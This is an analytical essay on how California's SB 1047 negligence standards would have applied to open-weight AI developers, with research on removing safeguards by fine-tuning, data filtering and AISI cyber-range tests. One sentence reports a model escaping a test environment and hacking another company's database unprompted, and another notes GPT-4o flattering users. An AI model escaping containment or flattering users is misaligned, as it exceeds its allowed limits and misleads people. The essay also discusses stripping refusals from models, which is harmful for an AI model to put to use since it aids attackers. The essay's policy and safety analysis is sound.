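The two sides balance when P equals B divided by L, which is 2%. If P is 0.5%, publication adds $100 million of expected harm but $400 million of benefit, and a reasonable company could publish. If P is 5%, the expected harm is $1 billion, and publishing is negligent. The model's usefulness and the company's conduct are the same in both cases.

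The break-even probability depends heavily on the size of the harm, and on whose benefits count:

| Harm | Size (L) | Break-even P if everyone's benefits count | Break-even P if only the company's benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest cyberattack the bill covered | $500 million | 80% | 10% |
| Major attack on the power grid | $20 billion | 2% | 0.25% |
| Pandemic that kills a million people, at $10 million per life | $10 trillion | 0.004% | 0.0005% |

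On these figures, the company could publish even if a $500 million attack were more likely than not, though few juries would be comfortable with that. For the pandemic, the break-even point is one chance in 25,000, and no test can measure a probability that small. From the same test results, one expert might estimate the chance at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000. Publication is negligent under the first estimate, which gives an expected harm of $10 billion, but reasonable under the second, which gives $100 million.

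The company also has to consider cheaper precautions. Suppose that P for the grid attack is 0.5%, and that waiting three months would cost $10 million but give the grid's operators time to fix their software and reduce P to 0.4%. The delay would prevent $20 million of expected harm. It would then be reasonable to publish the weights after three months, but negligent to publish them immediately.

### The safeguards clause and the release clause

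Section 22603(b)(3) of the enrolled text required a developer to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. This duty concerned conduct, so a developer who chose sensible safeguards and tested them properly would have complied even if an attacker later removed them. If no safeguard could survive publication, failing to provide one would not have been negligent, and the developer would have had to take only those measures that were still worthwhile.

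That argument would not have worked under the release clause, section 22603(c), because a developer can always withhold the weights. The release clause was therefore the more dangerous of the two for an open developer, and whether the bill would have amounted to a ban depends largely on what made a risk "unreasonable".

The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which is circular. The second Restatement of Torts, published in 1965, has a more helpful definition, under which a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act that creates it. To judge usefulness, courts consider the social value of what the act achieves and whether a less dangerous course would achieve it equally well.

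On that definition, the release clause required the same comparison as Hand's formula, so it did not prohibit releasing every model that might conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. In the power grid example, the company could have published the weights if the probability was 0.5%, but not if it was 5%.

A developer could still have satisfied one clause and arguably violated the other if its tests had missed something. Suppose a developer had tested its model thoroughly and estimated the probability at 0.5%, but the true figure was 5% because retraining brought out an ability that no competent tester would have found. The developer would have satisfied the safeguards clause. But the release clause applied "if there is an unreasonable risk", so the Attorney General might have argued that what the developer knew was irrelevant.

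A court would probably have rejected that argument. In negligence law, a risk counts only if a reasonable person could have foreseen it. In section 22603(a)(3)(A), the Legislature also described the developer's duty as "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But the release clause did not mention care, and a cautious lawyer would have warned a client about the omission.

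### What changed when assurance became care

An earlier version of the bill's exemption for models without hazardous capabilities used the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility". In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that "reasonable" appeared in so many of the bill's standards that it might be hard to interpret. The Legislature then changed the exemption's test to "provide reasonable assurance", which by July had become the general standard for covered models.

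Giving reasonable assurance requires a developer to reach a certain level of confidence about its model, whereas taking reasonable care requires it to act sensibly even if it remains uncertain. If competent tests of a model were inconclusive, a developer might have been unable to give reasonable assurance but could still have taken reasonable care. Calvin explained that the sponsors made the August change to reasonable care because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm.

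Brookings thought reasonable assurance, the standard that reasonable care replaced in the bill, had probably demanded more care and more confidence. But courts had much less experience with it than with reasonable care, which has centuries of precedent. Brookings expected the change to make developers less rigorous about safety but more certain of their legal position.

This especially helped developers who publish weights, because they could now defend themselves by showing that a reasonable developer would not have foreseen a given modification either.

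But the change did not help a developer who had already found that cheap retraining would make its model dangerous. The text the Senate committee studied in April prohibited releasing a model without a safety determination if an unreasonable risk remained. The August amendments kept a clause on release that applied to all covered models. Neither standard allowed a developer to publish a model once it knew the risk was unreasonable.

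### The four factors

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of "developers of comparably powerful models";
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

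All four concern how the developer worked, so a catastrophe would not by itself have proved carelessness. They would have helped an open-weight developer that retrained its own model in the ways an attacker might, recorded the results and found little danger.

SB 1047's testing requirements might have corrected a weakness in ordinary negligence law. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A worrying test result becomes evidence against the company that ran the test. Under SB 1047, a developer who had not run the test would have been in a worse position than one who had.

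As written, however, the factors applied only to whether a developer "exercised reasonable care". The release clause did not use those words, so an excellent protocol might not have helped a developer who published weights despite finding an unreasonable risk in its own tests.

The comparison with other developers' protocols could have put open developers at a disadvantage, because nearly all models above the bill's thresholds have been closed. A closed developer's protocol can include controls that an open developer cannot apply to other people's copies, so the Attorney General could have called the open developer's protocol inferior.

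The developer could have pointed out that the comparison covered the whole protocol, including the tests, and that its tests of retrained copies might have been better than those of its closed rivals. "Comparably powerful" was also broader than "covered", so the court could have considered open models that matched the developer's model in ability but were trained with less computing power. However, the bill did not require the developers of those models to write protocols, so there might have been little to compare. The developer could also have pointed out that no single factor was conclusive.

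An open developer could not have relied on having taken as much care as every other open developer, just as the owner of the tugs could not rely on other owners' habits. Publishing a certain kind of model could have been careless even if many companies did it.

Section 22603(i) also required developers to consider industry best practices and official guidance, but not to follow them. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts can use voluntary standards to decide what was reasonable, so a developer who departed from the practices or guidance would have needed a good reason.

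### Whether the benefits of openness would have counted

In the worked example, the break-even probability is eight times as high if the court counts everyone's benefits, not just the company's. Lee doubted whether a company could defend a release by pointing to "substantial offsetting benefits", while Mowshowitz assumed it could.

On the law, Mowshowitz was probably right about the August text. The four factors did not mention benefits, but the enrolled text did not say they were the only considerations. By using the words "reasonable" and "unreasonable", the Legislature brought in ordinary negligence law, under which courts can consider an activity's social value. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter liability partly for this reason. He argues that negligence can account for benefits to people other than the developer, while stricter rules might lead developers to withhold useful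 abilities. Like Lee, he raises the danger of suppressing "widely beneficial defensive tools".

No court has settled what reasonable care requires of a developer who publishes weights. The early lawsuits that Ramakrishnan lists are against companies that run their own chatbots, such as OpenAI and Character Technologies.

An open developer would have faced two difficulties even if the court had accepted the principle. The first is that the court would have considered whether a less dangerous course could achieve the same good. Many people who benefit from a published model could get much of the same benefit through the company's servers, so the developer could have counted only the benefits that publication added. Publication adds a great deal for a hospital with confidential records, but a startup that just wants answers from a capable model may gain only a lower price.

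The benefits of releasing the weights would also have been hard to prove. After a catastrophe, the victims are identifiable and the damage is known, but the benefits consist of many small savings and of attacks that never happened. A developer could have estimated the benefits and recorded the estimate before release, but it could not have been sure how much weight a jury would give that document. On this point, Lee's warning about cautious lawyers still holds.

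### When a model "materially enabled" a harm

A harm counted as critical only if a model had caused it or "materially enabled" it. The August amendments added the word "materially". Mowshowitz took it to mean that the model's contribution had to be significant and make a real difference to the outcome. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turned someone else's safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not have been responsible.

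This comparison with what would have happened otherwise predates the amendment. In the version the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April, a capability was hazardous only if it made possible a catastrophe that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model.

The enrolled text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a published model gave an attacker a poison recipe from a well-known website, any resulting deaths would not have counted as critical harm. Calvin explained that the exclusion did not cover information accessible only to specialists. If a model combined findings from obscure virology papers into usable instructions for a weapon, the harm would have counted, even though every paper was public.

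The exclusion would have applied only if the other sources were not covered models or their derivatives. Suppose two companies publish equally capable covered models, one after the other, and an attacker uses the later one. The second company could not have relied on the exclusion by showing that the first company's model gave the same instructions. It could still have argued that its release made no difference because the attacker would have used the earlier model instead, but the first company would not have had that defence.

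Models below the thresholds did count as other sources. This would have mattered increasingly after 2024, because open models became much more capable without becoming covered. If an ordinary person could have got the same instructions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the exclusion would have applied to a covered model that repeated them. The developer of a covered open model would then have been responsible only for what its model added beyond the uncovered ones. In the worked example, P falls for the same reason whenever a capable uncovered model appears.

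However, the exclusion covered only information, not attacks that a model carried out itself. Ramakrishnan notes that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database on its own. For harm of this kind, an open developer would have had to show that its model had not materially enabled the attack, perhaps because other available models could have done the same.

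The exclusion for combined software covered a simpler case. If someone connected a covered model to a hacking tool but used the model only to write the tool's user manual, any harm the tool caused would have fallen outside the bill, because the model would not have materially contributed to the tool's ability to do damage. The exclusion would not have applied if the model had chosen the targets.

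### When a stranger commits the crime

When a published model contributes to a catastrophe, the developer will often be able to blame a criminal. Courts have traditionally treated a stranger's deliberate crime as breaking the link between a careless defendant and the harm. The second Restatement keeps that rule, except where the likelihood of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against people who misuse models to attack infrastructure or build weapons. A developer who neglected that duty could hardly have escaped responsibility by blaming such a person.

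California's courts have considered both how dangerous an object was and how likely someone was to misuse it. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the state Supreme Court held that a woman who left the keys in her parked car was not responsible for an injury the thief caused. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court allowed a claim against contractors who had left a bulldozer unlocked. Young men who had been drinking started it and could not stop it. The court thought a bulldozer was likely to attract people who could not control it and could do much more damage than a car.

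A later case, *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), is closer to AI. Victims of a mass shooting in San Francisco sued the maker of the guns, arguing that it was negligent to sell the general public a weapon so well suited to killing many people. Their argument resembles the claim that some models are too dangerous to publish. The gunmaker won because a California statute protected it, but the Legislature repealed that statute the following year. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, no such statute protects software.

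*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) is more encouraging for developers. A driver using Apple's FaceTime video service crashed into a family's car and killed a child. The parents argued that Apple should have made FaceTime lock at driving speed. A California appeals court dismissed the case because Apple's conduct was too remotely connected to the crash to create a duty to the family. California judges also weigh the consequences for the community when deciding whether a duty exists, which gives them another way to consider a technology's benefits.

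A model that gives criminals little special help resembles Apple's phone, while one that would let a novice disable a power grid after an afternoon of retraining is more like the bulldozer. An open developer would therefore have needed to find out which kind it had before release. At least when the Attorney General sued, SB 1047 would also have removed the defence that succeeded in *Modisette*, that the defendant owed no duty. The bill itself would have imposed the duty, so the developer could have disputed only whether it had breached that duty and whether the breach had caused the harm.

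Legal scholars had already recognised that AI developers might be liable for other people's misuse of their models. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer, covers developers whose models "are used to inflict" large-scale harm as well as those whose models cause it themselves. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote it, argues in a later article that negligence law applies to open-source releases. It also applies to developers who carelessly hand over a highly dangerous model that works as designed. Product liability law, which can apply without carelessness, may not cover many open releases because it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution.

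Developers might also compare their models to general-purpose tools. Mukherjee and Chang expect some to cite the US Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by users of its video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. But that was a copyright case. In negligence, lawful uses count in the defendant's favour but do not rule out liability, so the maker of a bulldozer or truck still has to take care.

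A licence that prohibited criminal use would have done little to help a developer who published weights. Criminals ignore licences, and section 22606(c) would have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the act to users in exchange for access.

### Whether the duty fell harder on open developers

Alfonso De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, uses SB 1047 as an example of an implicit restriction on open models. He argues that broad duties of reasonable care favour closed models by placing a disproportionate burden on open developers, who cannot see or control how people use their models.

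De Gregorio is right about the practical difference. Because an open developer cannot fix other people's copies, it has to test more before release and leave a larger margin for error. In doubtful cases it may have to withhold a model that a closed developer could safely sell.

Mowshowitz replied that the extra burden would match the extra danger. Negligence law generally requires more precautions for more dangerous activities. A person who transports explosives must take more care than one who transports bricks, and people don't usually consider this discriminatory. De Gregorio also accepts much of the premise that open models carry extra danger, since he describes in detail how they can help less skilled attackers and how easily people can remove their safeguards.

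The reply is convincing only if courts weigh the benefits as carefully as the danger. Much of the value of an open model goes to people who pay its developer nothing. If a jury counted the full harm but only part of that value, the duty would have stopped some releases that would have done more good than harm. A jury would have been less likely to undercount the benefits of a closed model, because the developer's revenue is some evidence of what its customers gain.

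De Gregorio recommends a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for developers who follow good practice in testing and disclosure. SB 1047 offered no such protection. Even if an open developer had written the best protocol in the industry and followed it exactly, this would have been only evidence of reasonable care.

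## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

An open developer's ability to write a good safety protocol depended on which precautions still work after the weights are released. The critics' argument assumed that none do. Research since 2023 mostly supports the critics on training a model to refuse harmful requests, but the evidence is more mixed on keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. A developer whose model is too weak to help cause a catastrophe may not need a lasting safeguard.

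A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or screen all their requests, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o, a closed model, to show why the power to withdraw a model matters. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It would not be able to do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

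### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually build protection into a model's weights by training it to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups showed that fine-tuning could remove this training from any open-weight model they chose (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The Brookings estimate of less than $2.50 suggests that this was also cheap. By 2026, Casper and colleagues could cite thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning for innocent purposes can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken them by accident.

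Researchers have since tried to make refusals harder to remove, an approach called tamper-resistant training. They often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), citing Casper's review, reports that even the best of these defences withstand only several hundred steps when other people attack them. A developer who relied on the published claims would therefore have overestimated how well its model was protected.

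Hossain's team tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly degraded model is of little use to a criminal. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74.

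One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. The team itself then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack. The best cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, which might stop a casual user but not someone prepared to try harder.

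Most of the models had no more than 8 billion weights, far fewer than a covered model would probably have had. But in a smaller trial, a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.93, while the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83 under the same type of attack, so there is no sign that larger models resist better. The scores measure how readily a model answers many kinds of harmful requests, not whether its answers would help anyone cause mass casualties.

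Another approach, called unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model after training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that a very small amount of unrelated fine-tuning has restored it. Even when unlearning works, a capable model can use the same information if someone puts it in the prompt.

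These failures probably have a common cause. A model learns most of what it knows in its main training, and later safety training usually changes how it behaves without removing that knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them difficult. The critics are therefore right that no safeguard on released weights is unbreakable. But reasonable care did not require an unbreakable safeguard, and one that cost an attacker millions of dollars to remove would have reduced the risk considerably.

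### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

The most durable results so far come from removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. EleutherAI, which had written to Wiener about the bill with Mozilla and Hugging Face, tested this with researchers from AISI. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the team trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats. They searched for that text using key terms, and in one version of the filter they also used a small AI classifier to check some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data, including many harmless ones.

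The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. The models remained substantially resistant, withstanding over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

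The filter failed when the team gave a model the relevant passage along with the question, as a search tool might. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous topics prevented this failure, but no combination of defences withstood an attack combining fine-tuning with supplied text. This weakness matters less if the attacker could have found and understood the passage unaided, and more if a model can combine many specialist papers that a novice could not follow.

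O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as "not a very large amount". The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. On the usual reading of SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible for fine-tunes costing up to $10 million, about 100,000 times as much. The team thought good training data would be a bigger obstacle than computing power, because the research dataset they used and its accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, about a fiftieth of the bill's limit.

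Results on larger models are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, so this does not refute the *Deep Ignorance* result. But nobody has shown that the result holds for a model anywhere near SB 1047's thresholds.

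How well filtering works also depends on the kind of harm. It seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training data, such as how particular viruses behave, but it does not reliably suppress general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse. Casper and colleagues treat whether it would work for hacking as an open question, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A developer might remove virology papers without making the model less useful to a bank, but removing everything a hacker could use would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming.

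The researchers behind these methods do not present them as finished. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to invest in safeguards for open models, and it calls these methods promising but "early-stage and technically demanding".

### Testing what an attacker would gain

A safeguard is meant to stop people from misusing what a model can do. A developer can instead try to show that people would gain little from misusing the model even if every safeguard failed, because it lacks the dangerous ability or adds little to what they can already get. Removing the safeguards after release cannot undo that finding, because the tests assume the safeguards are already gone.

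OpenAI did an assessment of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acted as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but not build a similar one from scratch. They produced a version that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

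They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both areas. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The hostile version scored slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two were about equal. The hostile version was generally better than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, but on most tests at least one of those models already matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

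In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Neither the hostile version nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the hostile version did not reach High in either area, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

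Howard had argued that nobody could show a model was safe if others could retrain it for any purpose. The gpt-oss study partly answers this objection. It could not test every purpose, but it tested two of the most important for SB 1047, and it assumed an attacker's budget small enough that the bill would have left the original developer responsible for the fine-tuned model. A developer of a covered model could have run similar tests and included them in its safety protocol.

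The study may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because the team used small training sets and simple tools and did not try to restore the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Attackers' methods improve while the weights stay available, so an assessment from August 2025 is weaker evidence about what someone could do with gpt-oss in 2027.

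Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if no single release seems to matter. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and thought developers would then need new methods to keep releasing weights safely.

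### The cyber tests of December 2026

Sixteen months after OpenAI's models failed on simulated networks, two of their successors broke into a much harder one, Zero Energy, which AISI had spent five months building to simulate a company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. The models were told to take administrative control of the research network, but not how to do it.

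Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original research on the network's defences and built or repaired their own tools.

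*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff to notice the attack and respond. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The target was a research company, not the critical infrastructure named in SB 1047's definition of critical harm.

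AISI nevertheless thought the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, without human help, can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A developer can hardly argue that a model with that rating lacks dangerous abilities.

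AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models had their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not reflect how the public versions behave. This caveat is important for a closed model, but the test without safeguards is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to publish weights.

Closed models are not fully secure either. According to OpenAI figures reported by SecurityWeek in September, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attempts still succeed, but OpenAI can act against the people who make them.

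### How far behind open models are

Open models are still less capable than the Astra models, but they are only months behind. AISI estimated the gap by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. In July 2026 it put the lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability is similar, at four months.

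AISI made that estimate before it could test Kimi K3, which came out later in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested K3 on The Last Ones, an older and weakly defended AISI network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A full attack on the network takes 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, was the first model to complete it, and AISI reported in April that it had succeeded in three of 10 attempts.

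| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Kimi K3, July 2026 (17 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (16 steps) | 5 months |
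| First full completion of The Last Ones | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 months |

The last row understates the gap, because a single success in 10 attempts is not reliable performance. When K3 was evaluated, the best closed models averaged 28.5 steps. On a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, they gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 could solve some long exercises that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025, but the best closed models were still clearly better at sustaining an attack.

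The leading open models also had few working safeguards to remove. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint evaluation, and AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's occasional refusals barely hindered the institute's tests.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open models remained 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, an open model would match Astra between March and June 2027. This is only a projection, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed ones had made since April.

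### Releasing a model of that strength

If a developer had trained a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra and was deciding whether to release its weights, tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would now count against release. They would show that the model can break into hardened networks for a few hundred dollars, and that anyone who removed its refusals could use that ability.

None of the available safeguards would solve the problem. No tamper-resistant method in the *TamperBench* study withstood a determined attacker. Filtering training data might help against biological weapons, but probably less against hacking. In 2025, gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks in general, and the Astra models succeeded partly by working out new techniques themselves. A model that can do this may need little specialist text about hacking to learn from.

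The first developer to publish such a model could not argue that equally capable open models were already available. It could point to closed models, but that argument would be weaker because their developers can refuse requests and ban users.

Delaying the release of weights might reduce the risk. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases, in which a developer offers limited access before publishing the weights. Software companies and infrastructure operators could use that access to find and fix flaws. This works best against a model that exploits known flaws. A model that can discover new ones will remain useful to attackers after defenders have fixed the first batch, although defenders can keep using it too.

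The main argument for release is therefore Lee's point that a hacking model may help defenders more than attackers. The Zero Energy results do not settle whether this is true, because AISI tested only attack. But a developer that sold access through its own servers could give defenders much of the same help and still cut off attackers.

The critics were therefore right that no known technical safeguard would have made it clearly safe to release an open model this strong. If SB 1047 covered the model, it would probably have stopped a cautious developer from publishing it. But Kimi K3, the strongest open model in these cyber tests, was probably below the bill's compute threshold, so the first open model to match GPT-6.2 Astra might be too.

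## What a violation would have cost, and how much of that liability was new

If a developer had published weights without taking reasonable care, only the Attorney General could have sued it for breaching its duties under SB 1047. Employees could have sued over retaliation for whistleblowing, but the victims of an attack would have had to rely on other laws. After a catastrophe, the act's penalties, which Andreessen Horowitz called "massive", would have been a small part of what the developer owed.

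### Penalties and damages

Section 22606(a) of the enrolled text capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later violation at 30%. A court would have priced the computing power at average cloud rates at the time of training. Earlier versions had applied the same percentages to all non-labour development costs, which are usually higher.

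The penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Calvin explained that the sponsors added this condition in August to answer complaints about premature enforcement. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so the clause, read literally, allowed the full penalty for a violation that caused one burglary.

For a model that cost $150 million to train, the maximum penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for each later one. The bill had no rule for counting violations. A court might have treated skipping tests, omitting safeguards and publishing the weights despite an unreasonable risk as three violations. The maximum would then have been $105 million, with $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for each of the other two.

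Damages could have been much larger, for example if the same model had materially enabled a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage, the bill's threshold for such attacks.

| Remedy | What the Attorney General would have had to show | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, first violation | The violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk | Up to $15 million |
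| Penalty, each later violation | The same | Up to $45 million |
| Damages | The violation caused the loss | Up to $500 million |
| Punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud, by clear and convincing evidence | No stated cap; $500 million if equal to the damages |

The $500 million in damages is 33 times the maximum penalty for a first violation. The developer might have had to pay all of it, even though a hacker carried out the attack. In ordinary California negligence cases, each defendant who shares the blame for an injury is liable for the whole economic loss, and the hacker is unlikely to have that much money.

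Punitive damages would have required more than carelessness, such as malice, which in California includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The most likely target would therefore have been a developer whose own tests had shown the danger and who published the model anyway. The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it suggested that when compensatory damages are already substantial, the limit may be an equal amount.

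It is unclear whose losses the Attorney General could have recovered. The April version offered damages "to persons aggrieved", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the enrolled text says only "monetary damages". It sends penalties to a state enforcement fund but does not specify where damages go. If a court had limited the Attorney General to the state's own losses, victims would have had to sue separately for their own.

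### Injunctions before and after publication

The Attorney General could also have asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, without waiting for harm. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version said courts could order shutdowns only after harm or an imminent risk, but mentioned no such condition for civil penalties. In August the Legislature added that condition to the penalties and left injunctions without one.

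Calvin pointed out that under general California law, courts still grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary".

A preliminary injunction would have been easier to get against an open release than against a closed one. Before trial, California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A developer delayed by a few months would lose some goodwill and useful feedback, but publishing a dangerous model creates a risk that no later judgment can remove. If the company planned only to sell access, a judge could let the launch go ahead and order a shutdown later. The Attorney General would still have had to show that the release was likely to break the law.

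Once a model's weights were published, no court order could have retrieved the copies. A trade group ran into this problem in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, after people posted online a program for decrypting DVDs. In 2003 the California Supreme Court treated the code as speech but held that free speech rights did not automatically rule out an injunction. A lower court threw out the injunction the next year because the program had spread so widely that there was probably no trade secret left to protect.

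In April, CalChamber (2024) objected that a court could order a developer to delete its model. The August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies but kept "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge might still have ordered either. Deletion would have been a severe remedy against a closed developer, but it would have destroyed only an open developer's own copies and left everyone else's in use.

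The bill's reporting deadlines suited closed models better. The bill required a developer to publish its safety protocol before training began, but allowed it up to 30 days after release to submit its first statement of compliance, which included its risk assessment. The developer had to keep its test results but did not have to send them to the Attorney General before release. After reading the statement, the Attorney General could have asked a court to suspend a closed model's service, but an open model's weights might already have been public for a month. To stop an open release in time, the Attorney General would have needed an earlier warning, such as a worrying protocol or a report from an employee.

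The Attorney General might also have sought a penalty for a dangerous release before anyone used the model in an attack, by arguing that the release itself posed an imminent risk. A developer could have replied that "imminent" means about to happen, and that misuse of the weights might come years later or never. The Attorney General's argument would have been stronger if criminals were already known to be adapting the model.

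### What would have happened to licence disclaimers

Software licences usually disclaim liability. The MIT licence, which many open developers use, provides software "as is" and disclaims the authors' liability for damages. Meta's Llama licences also require users to indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs if a third party sues over their use of the model.

Section 22606(c)(1) would have voided contract terms that sought to waive liability for violating the act, obstruct enforcement of that liability, or shift it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. The section would have covered free licences too, because the exchange had to be for use or access, not for money.

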